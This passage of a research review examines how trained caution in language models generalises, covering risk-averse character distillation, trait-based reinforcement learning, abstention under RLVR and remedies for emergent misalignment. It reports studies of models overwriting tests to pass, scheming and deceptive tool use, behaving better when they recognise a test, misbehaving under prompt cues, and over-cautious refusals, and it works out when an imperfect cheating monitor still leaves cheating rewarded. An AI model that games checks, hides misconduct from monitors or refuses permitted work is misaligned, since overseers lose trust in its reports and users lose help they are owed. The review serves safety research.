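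The table shows how often, on average, choices matched the CARA target. For each model, the student is the one of twelve with the best score on the menus. The baseline is the best of the three other training methods on each kind of test.

| Model | Menus: untrained | Menus: student | Menus: baseline | New forms: untrained | New forms: student | New forms: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 53.7% | 69.1% | 55.3% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
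| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 39.3% | 43.3% | 28.1% | 95.0% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 85.6% | 65.6% | 47.2% | 77.2% | 85.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 52.6% | 75.0% | 82.9% |

On the new forms, the Qwen students averaged 0.90 and 0.95, against 0.46 to 0.57 for the baselines. On Gemma, the best baselines beat the student, though DPO did much worse than the student on both models. The opposite held on the menus, where the student was ahead on Gemma and behind on Qwen, so neither approach generalised better overall. The menu comparison also favours character training, because its student was picked as the best of twelve, while each baseline had only one run.

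Differences in setup may explain part of the split between the Qwen and Gemma baselines. The Qwen baselines were trained with a system prompt that framed the task, and with their reasoning in a separate thinking mode. The tests on new forms used no system prompt and turned thinking mode off. The Gemma baselines were trained with no system prompt and with their reasoning in the visible reply, so the tests were much closer to their training. The Qwen baselines could therefore have scored low because what they learned was tied to the training setup, an effect called conditionalisation. Training the Qwen baselines in the same way as the Gemma ones would test this explanation.

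The Qwen students' low scores on the menus may have a similar cause. The constitution describes an agent that writes out its calculation before choosing, but the system prompt for the menus told every model to return only a label, without explaining its calculations. The teachers, which had the constitution in their prompt, still scored about 85%, so the instruction didn't prevent them from choosing correctly. The students had only their training to go on and may have depended more on writing out the steps.

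Statements of identity such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than procedures beginning with phrases such as "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". On Gemma-4-31B, the six constitutions with identity statements averaged 80% on the menus, compared with 57% for the six with procedures. Adding worked examples usually lowered the score.

The amount of training had an even larger effect. The best Gemma-4-31B student was at 21% after 2 million tokens, reached 74% after 8 million and finished at 90.5%. The best Qwen3.5-9B student peaked at 59% after 1 million tokens and then declined slightly. If training had stopped at 2 million tokens, it would have looked as if Qwen had learned the character and Gemma had barely learned it.

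To check that the content of the constitution caused the change, the team distilled three control characters by the same method. Gemma-4-12B's menu score was 10% before training. A risk-seeking character lowered it to 4%, and a character who looked after a small town's mineral collection raised it to 22%. Some of the rise under the original constitution therefore came from distillation itself, or from something in the mineral character, but most of it depended on the statements about risk.

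### Template answers to an open question

The budget question showed most clearly how a model can choose well from a menu without having learned a preference that it can use elsewhere. Suppose, for example, that a model has $100 and can stake any part of it on a bet that it wins with a probability of 60%. A win pays as much as the stake. The CARA agent maximises its average utility by staking

ln(0.6/0.4) / (2 · 0.01) ≈ $20

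A coefficient of 0.10 would reduce the stake to about $2, and a risk-neutral agent would stake all $100. In the actual test, the CARA answer ranged from 8% to 69% of the budget, with a median of 13%. An answer counted as calibrated if it was closer to the CARA answer than to the over-cautious or risk-neutral one.

| Model and training | Median share put into the gamble | Median length of reply | Answers counted as calibrated |
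|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, SFT | 100% | 9 tokens | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, DPO | 50% | 5 tokens | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, student | 16% | 3,924 tokens | 75% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, SFT | 100% | 9 tokens | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, tie training | 100% | 9 tokens | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, student | 16% | 2,451 tokens | 86% |
| Gemma-4-31B, student | 0% | 2 tokens | 0% |

The demonstrations for SFT and tie training ended with a fixed phrase introducing the final answer, then an option label. The budget question had no options, but the baselines often still used this template and put the whole budget into the gamble. This is format leakage, but here the decision was wrong as well as the layout. After SFT, Qwen3.5-9B made the CARA choice in 69% of menus but never gave a calibrated answer to the budget question. The untrained Qwen models also usually staked everything, so the training apparently did not change their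 preference outside the menus.

A model that answered 50% to every question would always count as calibrated, because 50% is never closer to either of the other two answers. After DPO, Qwen3.5-9B's median answer was exactly 50% and its median reply was only five tokens long, so its score of 73% is poor evidence that it weighed the risks. The Qwen students' median answer of 16% was much closer to the CARA median, and their replies were long enough to contain the calculation.

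### Over-caution in Gemma-4-31B

Over-caution is a calibration error in which the model declines a gamble that its target agent would accept. Dhoot and colleagues tested for it with 64 offers on which the target agent would gamble but an agent ten times as risk-averse would not. The Gemma-4-31B student declined all 64. In the budget test, it put 0% or nearly 0% into every gamble, so every answer counted as over-cautious.

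The same student got every question right in the three other new forms, where the cautious option was correct. Its results are consistent with always choosing the safest option. The average of 75% doesn't show this because it leaves out the calibration test. Including it lowers the student's average to 60%, slightly below the untrained model's 62%.

The constitution alone didn't cause the error, since the teacher had the same constitution in its prompt and accepted all 64 offers. By the end of training, the student was also close to the teacher on the training prompts, with a KL divergence of about 0.02 per token. But those prompts were open questions without tables of probabilities, so the student had little practice at working out when a gamble was worth taking. In the budget test, the teacher's median reply was 764 tokens long and the student's was two, so the student had apparently learned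 the teacher's caution but not the calculation that limited it.

The Gemma-4-12B student accepted only 59% of the favourable gambles, but it probably copied this over-caution from its teacher, which accepted 58%. The Qwen students accepted 97% and 98%, and also chose cautiously in the other tests. Their results are the best evidence in this experiment that a measured dislike of risk can carry over to new forms of decision.

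Accepting favourable gambles does not by itself show that a model has learned a measured dislike of risk. All four untrained models scored 100% on the calibration test, because a model that simply maximises the average payout accepts every offer in it. The menus at the three main levels of stakes could not detect excessive caution, because they contained only "cooperate" and "rebel" options and none that only an over-cautious agent would prefer. A developer therefore needs good results on both kinds of test from the same model.

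### Other people's resources and immediate reward

In tests of other resources on Gemma-4-31B, the best student's rate of CARA choices rose from 23% to 81% for the model's own computing time, measured in GPU hours. The rate stayed at 15% for decisions about saving lives and rose only from 21% to 26% for a user's money. The benchmark counts a low rate on a user's money as a failure to generalise. However, the constitution includes the statement "My caution applies to my own resources, not everyone else's", so the narrow spread roughly matches the constitution.

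By the same reasoning, the wider spread in some other models could be a side effect. The best Gemma-4-12B student made the CARA choice with a user's money 57% of the time, up from 23%, and tie training raised the rate to 78%. Whether this is good depends on what the user wants, which a score that always counts the CARA choice as correct doesn't take into account.

Models also changed how they described themselves, sometimes much more than they changed their choices. After training with one of the constitutions, Qwen3.8-27B gave the risk-averse answer to 95% of questions about its attitudes, up from 53%. On the menus, it made the cautious choice only 33% of the time, so its answers greatly overstated how cautiously it chose.

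The most consistent side effect was a stronger preference for immediate reward. The team measured it with 1,000 two-option questions in which one option reflected this preference. The table shows how often the models chose that option, with the risk-averse figures averaged over all twelve constitutions.

| Model | Untrained | Risk-averse characters | Mineral collector | Risk-neutral character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
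| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.4% | 68.3% | 62.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 32.9% | 71.7% | 52.7% | 27.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 24.6% | 43.3% | 28.2% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.1% | 25.6% | 5.9% | 4.2% |

Distilling the mineral collector, a control character who says nothing about risk or money, produced more than half of this rise on the Qwen models, about a fifth on Gemma-4-12B and none on Gemma-4-31B. The evidence that risk-averse content itself strengthened the preference is therefore clearest on Gemma. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the untrained models on average, so a broad loss of ability is unlikely to explain the rise.

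Some of the change could follow from the target, though Dhoot and colleagues treat it as an unintended effect. The CARA agent gains almost nothing from money beyond the first few hundred dollars, so it would take $500 now over $1,000 later if there were even a 1% chance that the later payment would never arrive. With the same 1% risk, it would wait for $10 rather than take $5 now. If the trained models also took the $5, their impatience would go beyond what the formula implies. The published results don't separate the questions by reward size, so we can't tell from them whether the models were applying the target or had picked up a separate habit.

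## Caution trained by reward: other domains, later training and pressure

None of the risk-aversion experiments rewarded a model for its own cautious decisions. OpenAI has rewarded such decisions along with other kinds of good conduct, and Jagadeesh and colleagues measured how well the results lasted.

Caution that a developer rewarded in some domains can carry over to others, hold when a prompt pushes the model to be reckless, or survive further training. None of these implies the others. A model that has learned to warn users about both medicines and firmware might still drop the warnings when a user asks it to play a reckless doctor.

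### Downside-aware planning among fifteen traits

A language model wrote realistic conversations for the training data, each designed to test one of fifteen traits in one of twelve domains, such as health, law or engineering. Each conversation had its own grading criteria. The trait closest to caution is downside-aware planning, which means spotting serious hazards early, matching caution to the stakes and acting in reversible steps.

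In one example, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a tour in 50 minutes. This needs a firmware change, and most of the robots are in the middle of a job. The criteria favour the least risky plan that works, such as updating only a few robots on their chargers, with a way to undo the change. The training never rewarded caution alone, because other traits, including "dense usefulness" and "bounded initiative", reward getting things done.

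The trait conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. The control run started from the same model and used the same compute, but trained only on standard data. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored an average of 0.607 over seven traits, and the control scored 0.406.

| Trait | Control run | Trait-trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.371 | 0.542 | +0.171 |
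| Metacognitive transparency (showing assumptions and doubts) | 0.323 | 0.467 | +0.144 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) | 0.264 | 0.468 | +0.204 |
| Downside-aware planning | 0.372 | 0.576 | +0.204 |
| Power-asymmetry awareness (protecting the weaker party) | 0.499 | 0.724 | +0.225 |
| Anti-hierarchy governance (resisting decisions based on prestige) | 0.515 | 0.752 | +0.237 |
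| Universalizable fairness | 0.532 | 0.764 | +0.232 |

Downside-aware planning improved about as much as the average trait. Since the model trained on all fifteen traits together, some of that improvement could have come from rewards for other traits, such as truthfulness. Separating these effects would take a run that rewarded only downside-aware planning.

The traits may not be fully separable. Across 13 OpenAI models, scores for downside-aware planning had a correlation of 0.91 with scores on DeceptionBench, a test of deceptive behaviour. Part of what graders count as caution may therefore be honesty about risks. However, this was the highest correlation among seven traits, and picking the highest when there are only 13 models probably overstates the link.

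### Gains and losses on other evaluations

The trait-trained model beat the control on 44 of 53 evaluations outside the training data, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. After correction for multiple testing, 30 of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't name the three evaluations with significant losses, but they probably aren't among the ten on health and mental health, where the researchers found no significant loss. This makes the result harder to judge, because a loss on a test of helpfulness could be a sign of over-caution, while a loss on a test of deception would suggest a different problem.

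Another run used the same trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. It did not significantly improve results on any of ten selected evaluations, whereas the trait rewards improved results on seven. The gains therefore came from what the developers rewarded, not simply from practice on difficult conversations.

The helpfulness run also makes it less likely that the gains were chance differences between training runs. If such differences were large enough to explain the main results, the helpfulness run would probably have differed more from the control. The published error bars don't address this, because they cover only variation between test samples. Some variation between runs could still have contributed to the result on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. The trait-trained model scored 7.1 points higher than the control there, which is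 a surprisingly large benefit from conversations about traits like fairness and caution.

### Health alone, and everything except health

Two further runs tested whether good conduct carries over between domains. In the first, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, and none of the evaluations concerned health. The model scored higher than the control on 17 of 19 evaluations, significantly so on 14, and significantly lower on one. The average gain was 11.3 points.

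The largest gain reported in detail was on programming tasks that cannot be solved honestly, where the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The score for avoiding deception in written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. The score on a general test of misalignment rose from 0.840 to 0.877, a change small enough to be due to chance.

In the second run, which did the reverse, the trait data excluded health and science, yet the model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations about as much as the model trained on all domains. Neither result depends on an obvious overlap in subject matter between the training and the tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the two may still share something deeper, such as a general tendency towards honesty, and regard this as part of their hypothesis.

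These results are good evidence that rewarded conduct can spread across domains, but weaker evidence about caution. Not cheating on a programming task is more a matter of honesty than of weighing risks. The published scores for downside-aware planning come from the model trained on all twelve domains, so they don't show whether a model rewarded for caution about medicines would also roll out a firmware update carefully.

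Jagadeesh and colleagues add that OpenAI's models trained on a lot of health data tend to do especially well on tests of alignment and safety. There was no control run, so this pattern could have many causes.

### Refusals in ordinary conversation

Some of the new caution was useful. One test user planned to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a sedative, and asked only for calming film recommendations. The control model suggested films. The trait-trained model warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, urged the user to get medical advice, and offered films in case a doctor was already supervising the plan.

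To measure how often the models declined, the team had a grader label the replies as refusals, partial refusals or non-refusals. In the table, the first row is the average of the published rates for the seven traits, and the last column is calculated from the rates.

| Prompts | Control run | Trait-trained | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trait conversations | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.59 |
| Alignment evaluations | 13.2% | 23.9% | 0.73 |
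| Everyday chat | 1.5% | 2.7% | 0.60 |

Jagadeesh and colleagues report that refusals rose by 1.2 percentage points in everyday chat, compared with 10.7 on the alignment evaluations, and conclude that the model isn't becoming broadly prone to refuse. In log-odds, however, the two increases are similar, and the increase in everyday chat is as large as the one in conversations like those used for training. By this measure, the tendency to refuse spread almost completely. Users would still see only about 12 extra refusals per thousand everyday conversations, and we can't tell from the grader's labels how many of those were needless.

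A test of whether the model asks users unnecessary questions measures needless caution more directly. In cases where neither model refused, the score rose from 0.260 to 0.352 (higher is better). The model therefore seems to have become slightly more likely to refuse but less likely to ask unnecessary questions.

Refusals don't explain most of the improvement elsewhere. In cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, and the average gain across all 20 was 0.110. The gain averaged about 0.20 on the seven trait tests and about 0.06 on the other 13 evaluations. Leaving out refusals also removes some prompts where refusing was right, so these figures aren't a clean estimate of better judgement.

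### Anti-scheming tests and awareness of being tested

Jagadeesh and colleagues took two of their evaluations from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. Scheming means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason through a written safety policy before it answers, whereas Jagadeesh and colleagues' own models were trained on traits.

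The rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 68.0% to 39.4% on the anti-scheming test and from 91.3% to 67.8% on a test of deceptive tool use. But refusals rose by 10 points on the first test and 16 on the second. Where neither model refused, the anti-scheming score hardly changed (0.549 to 0.551), while the score for honest tool use rose from 0.050 to 0.122.

The extra refusals are too few to explain all of the nearly 29-point fall in scheming, so the two scoring methods evidently don't measure quite the same thing. Refusing may also be the right response in such a test. Still, the results are better evidence that the model avoids more of these tasks than that it does them more honestly.

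A model might also hide its misconduct better after training. To check this, the team had another model look for misaligned behaviour in the transcripts, then multiplied the share of bad cases it caught by the share of good cases it correctly cleared. On the anti-scheming test, this score rose from 0.740 to 0.907 after training, so the remaining misconduct was easier to detect.

Test awareness is a harder problem, because a model that is more careful when it recognises a test will score better than it behaves in ordinary use. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used real conversations, which are less likely to look like tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these 16, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. Since the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points, the gain on the other 37 averaged about 11.5.

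A rough calculation suggests that test awareness alone can't explain the gains. Suppose the trait-trained model labelled conversations as tests at the rates Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.2, 98.9% for standard tests and 5.4% for real use, and behaved better only when it did so. The gain on real conversations would then be about

11.5 · (5.4/98.9) ≈ 0.6 points

The actual gain was six times as large. The comparison is loose because the evaluations differ in difficulty and GPT-5.2 is a different model. Still, gains on artificial tests probably overstate the benefit to users, even if much of the improvement is real.

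### Hostile prompts

To test behaviour under pressure, Jagadeesh and colleagues put a role description before the conversations in five health and mental-health evaluations. One role is a bad medical adviser who gives misleading guidance, sounds certain when it shouldn't and leaves out important considerations. Another draws out harmful replies about mental health. They also used a helpful adviser, who is careful and open about uncertainty, to check that the model would still follow good instructions.

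| Role in the prompt | Control run | Change | Trait-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | – | 0.455 | – |
| Bad medical adviser | 0.144 | −0.251 | 0.336 | −0.119 |
| Harmful mental-health replies | 0.184 | −0.211 | 0.423 | −0.032 |
| Helpful medical adviser | 0.483 | +0.088 | 0.548 | +0.093 |

The bad adviser role lowered the trait-trained model's score less than half as much as it lowered the control's. The 95% interval for the difference between the two drops is 0.05 to 0.21. Both models responded equally well to the helpful role, so the training didn't make the model ignore roles in general.

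This is the most relevant result for caution under pressure, because the bad adviser's role consists largely of overconfidence and missing warnings. The protection was only partial, since the trait-trained model under that role scored lower than the control did with no role. All the roles and evaluations also concerned health, which the training data covered, and a determined user would try more than the few fixed prompts tested. No one has tested whether a model trained for caution in one domain would resist pressure in another.

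### Harmful fine-tuning

To test whether good conduct survives later training, the team fine-tuned two models on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice: one that had gone through trait training, and a version from before any reinforcement learning. The table shows how far their scores fell.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
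| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's written rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

In this experiment, trait training gave little protection on health, where the new fine-tuning trained the model directly against good conduct. It was much better at keeping bad conduct from spreading to other subjects, which is a form of emergent misalignment.

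Even that conclusion may overstate the traits' effect, because the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might make a model equally resistant. Fine-tuning the model from the standard control run on the same bad advice would test this.

Later training that rewards something other than caution is a more common threat to it than training a model to give bad advice, which developers seldom do on purpose. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite one encouraging case. In *Teaching Claude why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on documents that explain the reasons for good conduct, and some of the benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning.

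### How rewarding correct answers discourages "I don't know"

In ordinary RLVR, "I don't know" scores 0, like a wrong answer, because it doesn't match the correct answer. A guess therefore never scores lower than admitting ignorance, and sometimes scores higher.

Suppose a model writes eight replies to a problem: three right answers, three wrong answers and two that say "I don't know". Under GRPO, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each of the other five replies gets about −0.77. The six attempts average +0.26, so training makes the model attempt an answer more often instead of saying "I don't know". This is sensible when every training problem has an answer, but it becomes a harmful kind of policy bleed if the model also starts guessing at questions that have no answer.

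Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested for this effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used PPO to train four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They then gave the models unanswerable questions, some mathematical and some factual, such as where all aliens are located. The prompts explicitly allowed the models to answer "I don't know".

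Training reduced refusals in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The team then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. These are the refusal rates after training:

| Model | Word problems, standard training | Word problems, 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, standard training | Factual questions, 10% unanswerable |
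|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

Both kinds of run used the same algorithm, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to erase abstention. The outcome depends on whether the reward ever favours abstaining. One exception, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, learned to abstain reliably only when at least 30% of the problems were unanswerable.

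The last column is also direct evidence that a reward can spread caution across domains, because the models were trained only on mathematical problems and tested on factual questions. But all the factual questions were unanswerable, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every one would have scored 100%. Song and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the models recognised the limits of their knowledge. Showing this would require also testing the models on a matching set of factual questions they could answer.

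Accuracy on answerable maths problems mostly fell by 5 points or less. The largest falls, of up to 10 points, were on a test of only 40 problems. Accuracy fell further when the training data contained a larger share of unanswerable problems. When they made up half the data, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 55% to 45%. Flawed data may explain part of the drop. Reviewers found that about 13% of the edited problems in a sample were not valid unanswerable questions, so training could have rewarded the model for giving up on some problems it could have solved.

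### Abstention at different stages of post-training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of situations with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, missing details or no known answer. One question asked how much medicine to give a dog without stating the dog's weight, which determined the dose. A model could abstain by refusing outright, adding a caveat or asking for the missing detail.

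The team used the released versions of *Tulu 3* to measure each stage of post-training separately. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training made the model abstain more in most situations, but the RLVR stage reduced abstention. The same pattern appeared in the 70-billion-parameter version. In this case, ordinary later training that wasn't aimed at caution partly undid the caution that earlier training had instilled.

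A better-known result from the same work, an average fall of 24% in abstention, is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. It compares two reasoning models with the models they came from, but neither was itself trained with reinforcement learning in that step. One was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and the other was fine-tuned on reasoning text.

Models that stop abstaining may still recognise that a question has no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. A system prompt describing when to abstain made them do so more often. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. The drop in abstention therefore seems to be more a caution shift than a loss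 of ability. Kirichenko and colleagues, however, doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as a basic weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

### Setting a price for caution

Developers can make abstention worthwhile by changing the rewards. *Abstain-R1* (2026) and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) each propose a way to do this. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied the effects of changing the reward through a penalty λ for wrong answers.

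| Reward scheme | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual RLVR | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Song and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 1 if the question is unanswerable, otherwise 0 |
| *Abstain-R1* | 1 | 0 | −1 if answerable; if not, 0.3, or 1 if the model also identifies what is missing |
| *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* | 1 | −1 | Adjustable |
| Bottman and Oblomkov | 1 | −λ | 0 |

Each reward scheme implies a level of caution, as a coefficient of risk aversion does for gambles. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving any answerable question and can always identify what is missing from an unanswerable one. Under Song and colleagues' scheme, abstaining has the higher expected reward once the model is more than one-third sure that the question is unanswerable. The threshold is 60% under *Abstain-R1*, which penalises giving up on an answerable question.

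With Bottman and Oblomkov's penalty, a model that would be right with probability p expects p − λ(1 − p) from answering and nothing from abstaining. Answering therefore pays when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

A penalty of 9 should make a model answer only when it is more than 90% sure. A calibrated model would keep answering the problems it almost always solves and decline the rest.

Bottman and Oblomkov's model did not learn this distinction. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, where it initially got about 70% of its answers right, using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The model kept answering with a penalty of about 3, but with a penalty of about 9 it almost stopped in both runs. It then answered at most 3% of new problems, even though the reward favoured selective caution.

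One possible reason, based on their analysis, is that an update on one problem also changes the model's choice on others. In a related experiment on logic puzzles, they took the gradient of the log-odds of the model's verdict on each puzzle and measured the inner products between these gradients. Updates on one type of puzzle affected verdicts on the opposite type about as much as updates on puzzles of the same type did. They didn't report this measurement for abstention, but if updates to a model's decision to abstain also carry over between problems, a strong penalty would push it towards abstaining everywhere.

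A milder version of this over-caution appeared in code review. Two models earned a fixed reward for calling a program correct, or a larger one for reporting a bug and giving an input that made the program fail. When reporting bugs earned twice as much on average as calling buggy programs correct, the models still recognised most correct programs. When it earned three times as much, the share of correct programs they called correct fell from 80% to 45% in one model and from 74% to 52% in the other.

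### When a later reward favours bluffing

The logic puzzles also tested whether models keep answering honestly when the reward changes. A model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. It could say that the conclusion followed, which earned a fixed reward even without a proof, but was a bluff if the conclusion didn't follow. Or it could say that the conclusion didn't follow and list everything that did, which earned a larger reward, but only if a program accepted the list.

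In three runs at one set of payoffs, the model's share of honest answers fell to between 4% and 15%, then rose to between 20% and 47% by the end. The experimenters then used the same payoffs to train a copy that had first been rewarded only for valid proofs and lists. Its share of honest answers stayed at or above 67% in all three runs and ended between 78% and 82%.

The earlier training had raised the share of the model's lists that the program accepted from 66% to 77%. On average, an honest attempt earned 0.92 times as much reward as a bluff before that training and 1.07 times as much afterwards. Honesty may have survived largely because it now earned more reward than bluffing, rather than because the habit had become hard to change. On easier puzzles, a model with the same kind of earlier training did collapse into bluffing when an honest attempt earned only 0.60 times as much as a bluff.

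## Ways to keep a trained behaviour in its place

A developer may want a model to be honest on every kind of prompt but to joke only in a playful setting. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't distinguish between these aims. To control where a behaviour appears, developers can limit how much training changes the model, train on more kinds of prompt, correct the reward, or reword the training prompts. They can also leave training as it is and add an instruction when the model is in use.

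### Penalties for moving away from the original model

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared several remedies, mostly during SFT. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, and wanted a remedy to stop the harm from spreading without blocking the narrow training. The table shows their results averaged over the four subjects, with one run for each combination.

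| Remedy | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained subject | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| 5% benign examples, chosen at random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 5% benign examples, specially selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The KL penalty, computed on the training examples, removed most of the misalignment on general questions but also nearly half of the harmful answers in the trained subjects. In log-odds, it reduced the shift on general questions by roughly half and the shift in the trained subjects by roughly a quarter. This is better than the toy model of shared and context-specific parameters predicts, because in that model a penalty on the training prompts shrinks both shifts in the same proportion.

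How much a KL penalty interferes with learning depends on the task. Kaczér and colleagues also trained the model on algebra with the operator symbols swapped, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. The model solved between 30% and 38% of these problems without the penalty and at most 1% with it. The penalty did not hurt performance on questions in Faroese, which is rare in training data. UK AISI found that a KL penalty can also lead a model to leave cheating out of its written reasoning.

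A penalty computed on unrelated prompts is better targeted. In the toy model, it restrains only w₀, the general tendency, and lets the habit grow through w₁ in the trained context. But it penalises rare habits very little. When a habit rises from 0.1% to 0.73% of replies, the KL divergence is about 0.008, so with β at 0.1 the penalty reduces the reward by only 0.0008. The developer also has to choose prompts similar to those where the habit would otherwise appear.

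### Mixing in prompts where the habit does not pay

A developer who knows which habit to expect can add prompts from outside the trained context and score the habit there. For example, if the habit is joking, the added prompts could be tax questions. If the reward ignores jokes on these questions, replies with jokes score the same on average as replies without them, so GRPO doesn't make jokes rarer. A penalty for jokes makes them rarer, but only when a joke turns up in the rollouts. If 0.1% of replies contain a joke, fewer than 1% of groups of eight rollouts will include one, compared with about a third of groups if 5% of replies do. The penalty therefore acts mostly after the habit has spread.

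The toy model shows what full confinement costs. Suppose updates in the trained context raise w₀ by a total of G, and penalties on other prompts lower it by H. Only the updates in the trained context affect w₁, which rises by s · G. The shifts in log-odds are then

- trained context: G(1 + s²) − H
- everywhere else: G − H

To shift the behaviour by 4 in the trained context and not at all elsewhere, the push from the reward (G) and the push from the penalty (H) must both equal 4/s², where s is the context signal. Without the penalty, a G of 4/(1 + s²) would produce the same shift in the trained context. Confinement therefore takes twice as much push from the reward when s is 1 (4 instead of 2) and five times as much when s is 0.5 (16 instead of 3.2). When s is 0, confinement is impossible because the model can't tell the contexts apart. Using a distinctive system prompt for each setting should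 make confinement easier.

In supervised fine-tuning, adding examples of good answers on other subjects serves the same purpose as the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples to which deliberately misaligned models gave much lower probability than the original model did. They left out refusals, which had made replies less coherent. When they added these examples at 5% of the size of the fine-tuning data, the spread to other subjects almost disappeared, and the model kept the narrow behaviour.

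A small GRPO test on mathematics also measured whether the remedies interfere with learning. Accuracy was 90.7% without any remedy and 87.7% with a KL penalty. Alternating the reinforcement learning with SFT batches of benign examples gave 91.3% or 93.7%, depending on the number of examples added. The test involved no harmful behaviour, so it didn't measure how well the remedies contain it.

Mixing benign data into training can make misconduct harder to find without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But with a system prompt to format answers as Python strings, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the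 mixture was insecure code. Training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 benign examples gave a much lower rate of 0.41% under the coding prompt, though this was still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

This kind of separation would be a success if the goal were to limit jokes to playful settings. With harmful conduct, it means that a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt happens to resemble the training data. The cue also triggers a broad range of misconduct, including harmful advice and deception on subjects unrelated to code.

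### Correcting the reward and filtering the data

OpenAI addressed the goblin problem by removing the reward for creature words and, at the same time, filtering those words out of the training examples. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, compares similar remedies during reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B. One environment has programming tasks in which the model can overwrite the tests, and the other has medical conversations in which part of the reward is for flattery.

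In the programming environment, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of replies before training. After 200 steps of GRPO with no remedy, it cheated on about 79% of new problems. The experimenters then added a monitor that flagged cheating, and either subtracted a penalty from the reward for flagged replies or excluded those replies from the update.

With a perfect monitor, penalties kept cheating near 0%, while screening let it reach 0.9%. Both models also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Screening was slightly weaker because it ignored cheating instead of penalising it. Correct solutions that also overwrote the tests still earned rewards, so the habit of overwriting tests kept growing. Word filters on recycled data have a similar weakness, since they remove the listed words but may keep the mannerisms that came with them.

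Real monitors make mistakes, which changes the size of penalty that a developer needs. A reply in the right format earned 0.5, and passing the tests added 3. Cheating that the monitor missed therefore earned 3.5. With a penalty of 3 and a monitor that catches 90% of cheating, the average reward for cheating is

0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt that fails earns only 0.5, so cheating still earns more than failing honestly. If the monitor catches a fraction a of cheating, the penalty has to exceed 3/a to change this, or about 3.3 for a monitor that is 90% accurate. One of three runs with such a monitor did learn to cheat. A larger penalty would also punish honest solutions more heavily when the monitor flags them by mistake. With inaccurate monitors, penalties already reduced programming ability more than screening did.

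Penalties based on a monitor that read the model's internal activations kept cheating at 0% in all three runs, even though the monitor was only about 80% accurate during training. The experimenters suspect that it detected early signs of cheating. The programming experiments measured cheating on new problems of the same kind and didn't test whether misconduct spread to other subjects.

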